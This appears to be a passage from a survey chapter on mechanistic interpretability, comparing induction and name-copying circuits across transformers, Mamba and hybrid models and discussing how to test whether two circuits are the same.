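Ameisen and colleagues looked at the weights between transcoder features without reference to a prompt. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. Millions of features share the residual stream, so some have large weights between them by chance. These weights have no effect if the two features are never active together.

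To filter out such cases, they multiplied each weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how active $i$ is when $j$ is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{adjusted}}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

The adjustment multiplies the weight between features $i$ and $j$ by the average activation of $i$, weighted by that of $j$. A weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if this average is 4, and a weight of 6 becomes zero if the two features are never active together. After the adjustment, more of the top connections made sense, but some had extremely small original weights and ranked highly mostly because their features were often active together. The adjusted graph therefore partly reflects which features occur in the same texts.

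Some of the connections in Wang's census seem to be in use. In GPT-2 small, 2,066 pairs of neurons have a cosine of at least 0.5, while none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of such pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The earlier neuron may be driving the later one, or both may respond to the same words.

An ablation gives more direct evidence. Wang removed the 1,000 neurons most strongly coupled to GPT-2 small's induction heads, which eliminated 19.5% of the copying advantage, while removing random neurons eliminated 0.1%. Removing the top 100 eliminated less than 1%, so no small group of neurons is essential.

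Wang also used the map to look for residual stream directions that induction depends on. The method adds up how strongly all the heads, the embedding and the unembedding read or write each direction, takes the ten most used, and selects the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. Deleting these two directions from the residual stream removed 82% to 96% of the copying advantage in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%.

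But the deletion also damaged ordinary prediction. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss on natural text rose by 8.6 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 5,400. The increase was smallest in GPT-2 large, at 1.3 nats. The two directions are clearly important, but we can learn little about induction in particular from the Pythia results, because those models can hardly predict text at all without the two directions.

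An attribution graph records which features affected one another on a prompt, but omits their effects on attention. The census includes the connections that determine attention, without recording whether a prompt uses them. Neither method has yet shown that any three-node pattern is more common in transformers than chance would predict.

Wang's graph of attention heads would be a reasonable choice for such a test. After selection, GPT-2 small has 717 linked pairs of heads, only about five per head. A fair shuffle must preserve layer order and the number of layers between linked heads, because heads seven or more layers apart are about twice as likely to be linked as those in neighbouring layers. Repeating the count on models that differ only in their random seed would show whether any excess of feedforward loops is a consistent result of training.

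## Induction and name copying outside the transformer

The induction and name-copying circuits described so far depend on attention heads, which can look up any earlier token directly. Mamba, a language-model design from 2023, has no attention heads, so its circuits cannot have the same parts as a transformer's. This makes Mamba a hard test of universality, and attention could not explain any algorithm that its circuits turned out to share with a transformer's.

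### How Mamba remembers

Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network. It processes text one token at a time, and each layer has a state, a fixed-size block of numbers that it updates at every token. The layers add their outputs to a residual stream, as in a transformer. Each layer can move information between positions only through its state and through a short convolution, which replaces the vector at each position with a weighted mix of that vector and the three before it.

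In Mamba-2, a later version, each token updates the state $S_t$ by

$$S_t=\lambda_t\,S_{t-1}+k_t\,v_t^\top,$$

and the layer's output is $y_t=S_t^\top q_t$. Here $v_t$ is what the layer stores at token $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state survives. The layer also computes the vectors $k_t$ and $q_t$ at each position. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, expand the output into a sum over all the tokens so far:

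$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}(\lambda_{s+1}\cdots \lambda_t)\,(q_t^\top k_s)\,v_s.$$

This looks much like attention, with $q_t$ as the query, $k_s$ as the key and $v_s$ as the value. But there is no softmax to sharpen the match, and the layer cannot go back to an earlier token because it keeps only the running total in $S_t$.

Items stored in a recurrent model's state can interfere with one another. Suppose a state with two-dimensional keys holds three pairs: A–2 under the key (1, 0), C–3 under (0, 1) and F–9 under (0.6, 0.8). A query for F returns "9" with a weight of 1, but also "3" with 0.8 and "2" with 0.6. A transformer avoids this interference by storing a separate key and value for every token. Dao and Gu (2024), who introduced Mamba-2 in *Transformers are SSMs*, attribute recurrent models' trouble with looking up numbers in a phone book to the state's finite capacity.

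In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) calculated how large a simplified one-layer Mamba must be to recall facts from its context reliably. The product of its embedding size and state size must grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

### Induction within one layer

Koren and colleagues also constructed a minimal circuit for this kind of recall. The convolution places each token's vector $u_s$ next to its predecessor's, $u_{s-1}$. The layer uses the predecessor as the key, the current token as the query and the stored token as the value. If nothing decays, the output is

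$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}u_s\,(u_{s-1}^\top u_t).$$

When "Mrs" appears a second time in a text, the term for the token that followed the first "Mrs" stands out in the Mamba layer, so the layer outputs "Dursley". A transformer's induction head also compares the current token with a stored predecessor, but it needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer to supply that predecessor. In Mamba the convolution supplies it, much as smeared keys did in the one-layer transformers of Olsson and colleagues.

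To see whether a Mamba trained on ordinary text works this way, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, path patched Mamba-130M on random sequences of the form A B … A. One layer at a time, they first replaced the state just before the second A with the state from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. Replacing the state of layer 17 (of 24) lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10. Layer 20 was the only other layer with a consistent effect, and replacing its state lowered the logit by at most 2.

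They then patched layer 17 at individual positions, before and after the convolution. The table shows the change in B's logit across five distances between the two As.

| What was patched in layer 17 | At the first A | At B | One position after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the convolution, with A changed | −8.3 to −11.4 | −1.5 to +0.7 | 0.0 to +0.2 |
| Before the convolution, with B changed | 0.0 | −9.1 to −15.2 | −0.1 to +0.3 |
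| After the convolution, with B changed | 0.0 | 0.0 | −9.1 to −16.8 |

Each token's information stays at its own position until the convolution moves the relevant information to the position after B. In "Mrs Dursley was", for example, the pair "Mrs Dursley" enters the state at "was". Wang, Ge and colleagues call this delay the off-by-one motif.

The convolution can produce the delay because it has a separate weight for each of the four positions it covers. It seems to give little weight to the current vector and to combine the previous two, whereas storing the pair at B would require combining the current vector with the one before. The design does not require the delay, since Koren and colleagues' minimal circuit stores the pair at B. Wang, Ge and colleagues do not know why the delay forms.

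The two designs thus carry out the same steps with different parts.

| Step | Transformer | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Link B to the preceding A | Previous-token head | Convolution in layer 17 |
| Position where the link forms | B | One after B |
| Find the match and retrieve B | Induction head in a later layer | State of layer 17 |

### The same task, different wiring

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared architectures more directly by training small models from scratch on the same artificial data. Each prompt listed 32 key-value pairs and then repeated one of the keys, and the model had to predict the matching value. In a shorter example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is "3". The best transformers gave the right answer a probability of essentially 100%, and the best Mamba gave it 90%.

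To locate the step that links a key to its value, the researchers replaced the first "C" with another key, which removed the information needed to answer. They then restored the original vector at a single position between the first and second layers. In the transformer, restoring it at the "3" recovered the answer, so the first layer had already recorded the key there. In the largest Mamba, restoring it at the "3" left the probability of the correct answer at about 5%. Restoring it at the final "C" brought the probability back to 90%, so Mamba's first layer had already completed the retrieval.

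Mamba learned the task only when its convolution covered at least two tokens. Patching inside the layers showed that the convolution carried the key forward, but it delivered the key to the value's own position in only one of ten trained models. This fits the off-by-one motif and suggests that the delay does not come from natural text.

Arora and colleagues also devised a task in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. Mamba could learn this task without convolutions, and it then used two layers, as the transformer does. Mamba can therefore learn either this arrangement or its usual one-layer one, depending on which components are available.

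### Names in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a larger model, Mamba-370M, on a version of the indirect-object task with three names. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the model has to complete the next sentence, "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", with "Lucas". It gets about 96% of such prompts right.

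Resampling each layer's input suggested that layers 0 and 39 of the model's 48 were important. The researchers then searched for the smallest sets of layers that have to move task information between tokens. Layers 15 and 39 were in every set, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them, so it probably processes each token separately. Layer 39 writes its useful output at the last token, so its role resembles that of GPT-2 small's name movers.

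Here too, names enter the state one position late. Patching the separate weights of layer 39's convolution showed that it shifts each name forward by one position. Wang, Ge and colleagues saw the same delay on this task in Mamba-130M, but both models belong to the same series and were trained on the same dataset, the Pile.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also tested how layer 39 represents names. They averaged the vector entering the layer's state over many prompts for each name at each position in the sentence. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were largely interchangeable, but they did not work well in the second sentence, where names recur. The model must therefore mark repeated names before layer 39, and the convolution reaches back too few tokens to do this alone.

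The interchangeable positions may distinguish Mamba from GPT-2 small, whose S-inhibition heads rely more on where the repeated name first occurred than on which name it is. But Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could not rule out that other parts of Mamba corrected the wrong position. They did not trace how the model detects or suppresses a repeated name, so the evidence covers only the final copying step of the three-step algorithm.

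### Gathering and aggregating

Retrieval from longer prompts also divides into two steps. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) describe a gather head, which condenses a segment of text, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into the vector at its last token. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer then reads these summaries and retrieves the relevant one. The aggregate head resembles the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla, but it also works on other retrieval tasks.

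Bick and colleagues first removed all of Llama-3.1-8B's layers after layer 17 and kept only one attention head in each of the last two remaining layers. This reduced model still scored 66.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Without the gather head it scored 24.4%, and without the aggregate head 25.6%, both close to chance. Its average stayed at 39% on knowledge tests that do not require choosing a letter.

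The collapse was so complete partly because pruning had left no other heads in those layers to compensate. When the full model had to recall one of 20 stored pairs, removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

Recurrent layers have no attention weights, but the products that multiply each $v_s$ in Mamba's output can be read like attention weights. Bick and colleagues found gather and aggregate heads in two recurrent models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. When they restricted the chosen heads in these models and in Llama to the positions needed for gathering or aggregating, MMLU accuracy did not fall. Llamba is weak evidence of convergence because it was trained to imitate Llama and has these heads in the same layers as Llama. Falcon-Mamba was trained separately, and its heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64, roughly halfway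 through the model, as in Llama.

The recurrent heads are less precise because their weights spread onto neighbouring tokens. The reduced Llama needed one aggregate head to reach 98% of its score, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%. A version of Llamba whose layers had each learned separately to imitate Llama's scored only 33% on MMLU. Replacing its layer 17 with Llama's original raised accuracy to 50%, while most other replacements had little effect or lowered it.

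### Models with both kinds of layer

Many newer models are hybrids that combine a few attention layers with many recurrent ones. When Bick and colleagues disabled aggregation in nine attention heads of one such model, Zamba2-7B, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at 70%. The intact recurrent layers could not compensate. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) proposed more generally that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention layers.

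Later work attributes part of the lookup to the recurrent layers. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs and asked for the value of one key. Layer 19, an attention layer, retrieves the answer, but the three recurrent layers just before it largely determine which key it looks up. When the researchers copied those layers' output at the last token from a prompt about "banana" into one about "ginger", the model gave the value for "banana" in 99% of cases. Most of the effect was on the attention layer's query, with little on its keys.

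Removing the three layers left accuracy at 100% because later attention layers could still find the answer. A simple ablation would not have revealed the three layers' role, as with name movers in GPT-2 small.

Zeng and colleagues then swapped these layers between Granite 4.0 and Qwen3.5 models, which were trained independently and use different recurrent designs. This is a more demanding test of shared function than comparing separate ablations. A 1-billion-parameter Granite model answered 1% of the questions correctly without its own query-building layers, and 92% with those of Qwen3.5-0.8B in their place. The researchers had to fit linear maps to translate between the two residual streams, but the maps alone do not explain the result, because accuracy was only 28% when they switched off the recurrent computation in the Qwen layers.

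The exchange does not always work so well. Putting layers from a larger Granite model into Qwen3.5-9B gave 46%, compared with 35% with the layers removed and not replaced, and 75% with the original layers. That Granite model splits the computation across two groups of layers with attention in between, which the transplant left out.

Kale and colleagues found a similar division of labour when a question requires an intermediate step. If a story says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first identify Alice as the owner. They copied the vector at the last token into another story, where Alice was somewhere else. If the vector already held the answer, the model would favour the garden. When taken from just before the layer that does most of the lookup, the vector mainly made the model favour Alice's location in the new story. In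 four hybrids, recurrent layers carried the name forward and an attention layer used it to find the place.

But in four of seven hybrids, the recurrent layers after the last attention layer also influenced the answer. When Kale and colleagues changed which place these layers stored with Alice, the odds of the new place rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, usually too little to change the model's first choice. One of the four, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, was made by pruning and distilling a larger model that showed no such effect, so models in the same family can differ on this point.

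### Shared features and shared training data

Agreement between architectures could also come from the models' training data. Wang, Ge and colleagues' broadest comparison used Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which share a tokenizer and were both trained on the Pile. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of each model, with 24,576 features per layer. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens of web text.

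The average best correlation between features in the two architectures was 0.74. The ceiling for this comparison is about 0.81, the average for two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model, because even they do not learn identical features. Two Pythia models with different seeds averaged 0.76, so changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed. Matching features also tended to occur at the same relative depth, but individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures.

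The strongest matches are the least surprising, because features with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, and would be useful to any model with that token in its vocabulary. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The comparison with a second Pythia model partly corrects for these easy matches, since simple features match there too, but that model was also trained on the Pile. The small gap shows that architecture matters little when the data are the same, but not whether the features would match if the data differed.

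In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93. Transformers trained on two different text collections also went through similar phases, first matching the frequencies of single words and then those of longer sequences. The choice of collection may therefore matter less than the statistics that English texts have in common. But this evidence concerns predictions, and models can make similar predictions with different circuits.

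Shared training text is a less convincing explanation for the induction algorithm. Arora and colleagues used no natural language to train their models, yet both the transformer and Mamba learned to link a key to its value and then retrieve it. The two models arranged these steps differently despite training on the same kind of examples, so data alone do not determine the circuit. The task is the more likely common cause. A model that continues a repeated sequence must somehow record which token followed which, and its architecture influences whether a head or a convolution does this, and at which position.

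## When two circuits count as the same

A transformer and Mamba can continue a repeated sequence in similar steps using different components, so whether they have "the same circuit" depends on whether one compares the steps or the components. Even within a single model, two searches for the same circuit often return different edges. Researchers therefore need to know how much two circuits can differ when nothing important has changed before they attribute a difference to the models.

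### Overlap, transfer and interchange

The simplest measure is edge overlap, usually the Jaccard index. It divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number found in either:

$$J(C_1,C_2)=\frac{|C_1\cap C_2|}{|C_1\cup C_2|}.$$

Suppose one circuit has the edges A→B, B→D, A→D and D→output, and another has A→B, B→D, A→C, C→D and D→output. They share three of the six edges that appear in either circuit, so the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5.

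The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined, depends on their sizes. If a circuit lies entirely inside one twice as large, their overlap is only 0.5. Two random selections that each contain a fraction $p$ of the model's edges overlap by about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.03 for circuits with 5% of the edges and 0.33 for circuits with half. To compare circuits from two models, researchers must first match the nodes by role.

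A transfer test instead checks whether a circuit found on one set of inputs also works on another. For example, if the circuit found on two-name prompts has a faithfulness of 0.6 on three-name prompts, and the circuit found on three-name prompts has a faithfulness of 0.9 on them, the shortfall is 0.3. Transfer can succeed in only one direction, for example when one circuit contains all the necessary parts of the other plus an extra part.

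Interchange uses activation patching to test whether changing a value inside the circuit changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. For example, XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes V = "at least one input is 1" and W = "both inputs are 1", then outputs 1 if V is true and W is false. On the input (0, 0), V and W are both false, so the output is 0. If a network stores V in some neuron, copying that neuron's activation from a run on (0, 1) should change the output to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

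These measures can easily disagree. If a signal can reach the output through either of two components, two circuits that each include a different route may share no edges, yet both work on every input. Two circuits of ten edges can also share nine, an overlap of 0.82, and each still fail on the other's inputs because it lacks an edge on the only path that handles them. And two circuits may both give correct answers on all inputs while computing different intermediate values, so transfer succeeds and interchange fails.

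### Many explanations of one small network

More than one circuit can pass the tests, which makes it harder to choose between them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined every subgraph of a small network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 subgraphs that gave the right answers on their own. They also found an average of 535.8 ways to label each subgraph's neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activity, or more than 45,000 labellings in total.

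They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 ways to assign those values to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so passing the interchange test did not show which algorithm the network uses.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. In their experiments, explanations became less identifiable as networks grew. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but did not make the explanations identifiable.

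XOR is easy to fit because it has only four distinct inputs, whereas a language-model circuit has to match the model on hundreds of prompts, usually on a graded score. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but that part was about as small as the XOR network.

An explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts how interventions will change the model's behaviour. Such an explanation may be enough for controlling one model, but it doesn't show that two models share a mechanism. If each model has many valid explanations, a researcher who looks for a match will probably find one. A match is better evidence if the researcher specified the algorithm in advance and showed that a rival algorithm fails.

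### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Repeated searches can show whether different circuits in a language model perform the same task, even though nobody can list every subgraph. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched 75 times for circuits that perform one copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. The model has to supply the target, which an induction circuit can do.

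The researchers sorted the words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data. The task was the same in every band, and only the familiarity of the words changed. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands. For each model and condition, they ran ACDC, the greedy edge-deleting search, three times on newly generated prompts.

The circuits showed only weak signs of specialising by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more edges, and in all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. But the difference in overlap was only 0.013 to 0.032, comparable to the variation between repeated searches on the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a given band appeared in all three searches.

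To test whether the differences affected behaviour, Bayat Makou and colleagues separated the edges that appeared in all five bands from those that appeared in only one. The single-band edges could not do the task at all on their own. Adding them to the shared edges raised accuracy almost equally on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010.

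| Model | Circuit edges found in all five conditions | Share of circuit accuracy from those edges alone | Benefit of one band's edges that carries over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 51% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 36% | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 39% | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27% | 14% | 97% |

In the larger models, the edges common to all five conditions are far from a complete circuit. But the edges found in at least three conditions recover at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has several interchangeable routes and that ACDC keeps different ones in different searches. They call the resulting differences "phantom specialization". The edges common to all five conditions include the connections of every induction head in Pythia-1B and seven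 of the eight in Pythia-410M.

A node-level test would have hidden this pattern. When the researchers kept all outgoing edges of every node in the common core, the core's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B.

They also swapped activations between bands, replacing the residual stream at the last token with the stream from a prompt in another band and checking whether the model then predicted that prompt's target. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. This result is weaker than it sounds because the swaps were late in the network, at layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By then, the stream may already hold the answer, in which case the swap would succeed even if the model had reached that answer differently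 for common and rare words.

Two other results, both from Pythia-1.4B, complicate the conclusion that all the circuits are equivalent. Circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The larger circuits for rare words contain most of the others, which would explain the gap without a separate mechanism, but the smaller circuits are evidently not full substitutes for them.

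The study also has no positive control, a pair of different mechanisms that its tests can tell apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to create one by asking a model for the word before a repeated sequence instead of the one after it, but the model got every prompt wrong. They describe the lack of a positive control as their most important limitation. Two circuits might therefore pass the tests for equivalence even when they are not equivalent.

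### Variants of one task

Which circuit works can depend on more than how familiar the words are. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object to the usual practice of averaging scores over a dataset and treating the result as the mechanism for a task. They first show that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms.

One experiment mixed addition problems with entity binding, in which a prompt describes the contents of several boxes and asks what is in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and this high faithfulness did not indicate that the circuit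 was a mixture. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

In their main experiment, Rai and colleagues compared 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some variants of the indirect-object task had three names instead of two, and the entity-binding variants differed in which box the question was about. The researchers ran EAP-IG, which scores edges by their gradients, on each variant and kept the top 5%. They then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task, and counted a failure if faithfulness fell short by more than the noise from resampling the test prompts.

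| Task | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened gradually as the positions got further apart. Edge overlap also fell gradually, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

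Across all 136 pairs, however, edge overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied three-quarters of the pairs. One-way transfer, the most common outcome, is also ambiguous. Adding three numbers probably requires everything that adding two does and something more, so the circuit for three could work on both while the circuit for two fails on the longer sums. Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs with no transfer as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Some of those failures might still come from the search, since the noise estimate does not include the variation from repeating the search on new prompts.

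They also tried to find the different mechanisms without the variant labels, by grouping prompts with similar edge scores and searching for a circuit in each group. The groups mostly separated the two variants in all seven of these pairs. But the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them in only four pairs, compared with two when the groups were random. For the other pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than grouping at random. The method can suggest where to look for separate mechanisms but can't yet be used to test for them.

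### Circuits that are not specific to their task

A circuit may transfer between inputs just because it contains parts that the model needs for almost any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore measured consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter across examples of a task, and specific if removing it damages its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

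They studied six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easier and harder halves of a science exam. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of heads and MLPs with the highest scores. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these lists. An example's consistency is the share of its list that belongs to the task's circuit, so if 35 of 40 components belong, it is 87.5%.

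To measure specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing one of the other five lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points. Li and Subramani repeated both measurements with individual MLP neurons in place of whole components. They also used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. RelP replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

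| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but hardly consistent. The component circuits contained important parts, since ablating them did more damage on most tasks than ablating random components of the same types. But those parts were about as important for the other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features gave almost the same result as circuits of neurons, so using a more interpretable unit was not enough to make circuits both consistent and specific.

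Much of the overlap between tasks comes from whole MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits are MLPs, and one of the three heads mostly attends to the start of the text. In the two Gemma models, MLPs make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a list of 10% of them has 23 entries. Only 26 of the components are MLPs, so two lists of 23 MLPs would share at least 20, an overlap of 0.77 or more, even if the tasks were unrelated. High consistency is partly automatic for the same reason.

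The choice of method affected circuit overlap more than the choice of task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. If one team used EAP-IG on Llama and another used RelP on Qwen, their circuits could look very different even if the models worked identically.

Li and Subramani argue that circuits can share components without sharing an algorithm, and that earlier comparisons between tasks did not distinguish the two kinds of sharing. This objection is weaker for the names and colours circuits in GPT-2 medium, because the circuits for two other tasks had little in common with the names circuit, and the forced-attention experiment tested the shared connections directly.

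### The same heads with different signals

Two circuits can contain the same heads, joined in the same order, while different information passes between them. Franco and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, where the signals between heads depended on the order of the names. They broke each head's QK matrix into separate directions, and counted two prompts as sharing an edge only if both used it with the same direction.

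Head 9.9, a name mover, received such different signals for the two name orders that the summaries of those signals pointed in partly opposite directions. When the right answer was the later name, four heads marked it with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it was the earlier name, head 9.9 relied on vaguer signals about repetition and sentence structure. These labels are suggestive at best, since only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test for having a meaningful description.

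Pythia-160M's circuits formed smaller groups that followed the wording of the prompt, such as whether it began with "While" or "Then", rather than the order of the names. Averaging over name order therefore combines distinct groups in GPT-2 small but not in Pythia-160M, so a comparison of the two models could give different answers depending on the mix of prompts.

The method also adds detail to the finding that models share circuits across languages. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts. The circuits grouped mainly by name order, and within each order by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and distance on the language family tree was 0.88, although there were only six language pairs.

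Researchers do not yet know whether different signals amount to different mechanisms. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group of prompts works on another. One could test this by copying the signal that head 9.9 receives in a prompt with one name order into a prompt with the other order. If the head still attended to the right name, the two signals would be alternative ways of conveying the same thing.

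### One task, several mechanisms, many circuits

The results in Bayat Makou and colleagues' *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* agree with Rai and colleagues' results on the task the two studies share, although the paper's title seems to contradict the claim that a single task can involve many mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied copying from a repeated sequence. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, sequence completion was the only task on which every pair of variants transferred both ways.

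The studies also changed their prompts in different ways. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves every step of copying unchanged. Asking about the eighth box instead of the first, or adding a third name, may require information that the original circuit did not have to carry, so it is unsurprising that these changes affect which edges the model needs.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as the same circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for common words did much worse on rare words than the circuits for rare words did on common ones. Rai and colleagues might well have classified this as one-way transfer, while Bayat Makou and colleagues see a smaller and a larger version of one mechanism. The second reading can be right, because a circuit may fail to transfer only because it lacks a part. When prompts repeated both names, for example, adding a few edges to the indirect-object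 circuit brought its behavior closer to the full model's, and the main heads kept their roles.

A model may have two mechanisms for one task, and a search may return any of dozens of edge lists for each. Differences between lists are therefore weak evidence of how many mechanisms there are, and a single list can include two. The result also depends on what is compared. Comparing whole components makes unrelated tasks look alike, while comparing edges or signals can make repeated searches or similar prompts look different.

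### Tests for recurrence across models

Before claiming that two models share a circuit, researchers should check the results within each model. They should use the same search method and prompts in both models, and repeat the search on new samples. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, keeping only the edges found in most searches. If the circuits from two searches in one model overlap by 0.4, the same overlap between two models, after matching heads by role, is not evidence that their circuits differ. Each circuit should also transfer across variants of the task. If one doesn't, researchers should divide the prompts into groups and compare the models one group at a time.

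Pooling results from models of different sizes can be misleading. In the Pythia study, the share of edges common to all conditions correlated with the relative size of the circuit at 0.96 across all the models together. Within a single model the correlation averaged only 0.01, so the apparent relationship came entirely from differences between the models.

What else is necessary depends on the claim:

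- **Role.** Ablating the matched heads should damage the task in both models, and damage it more than ablating the circuit for an unrelated task. Otherwise the heads may only be generally useful. The researchers should allow for backup heads, which can hide the damage.
- **Wiring.** The matched connections should pass a test that keeps only the selected edges, not every outgoing edge of the selected heads.
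- **Algorithm.** Changing an intermediate value should have the predicted effect in both models. The researchers should make the change before the answer is already present in the residual stream, and show that at least one plausible rival algorithm makes worse predictions.

The most direct test is to put part of one model into the other, with a control for the map between their residual streams, as Zeng and colleagues did with Qwen and Granite. Each of these tests also needs a positive control. Small transformers trained to use either the Clock or the Pizza method of modular addition could serve as one, if researchers can agree on how much the two methods differ.
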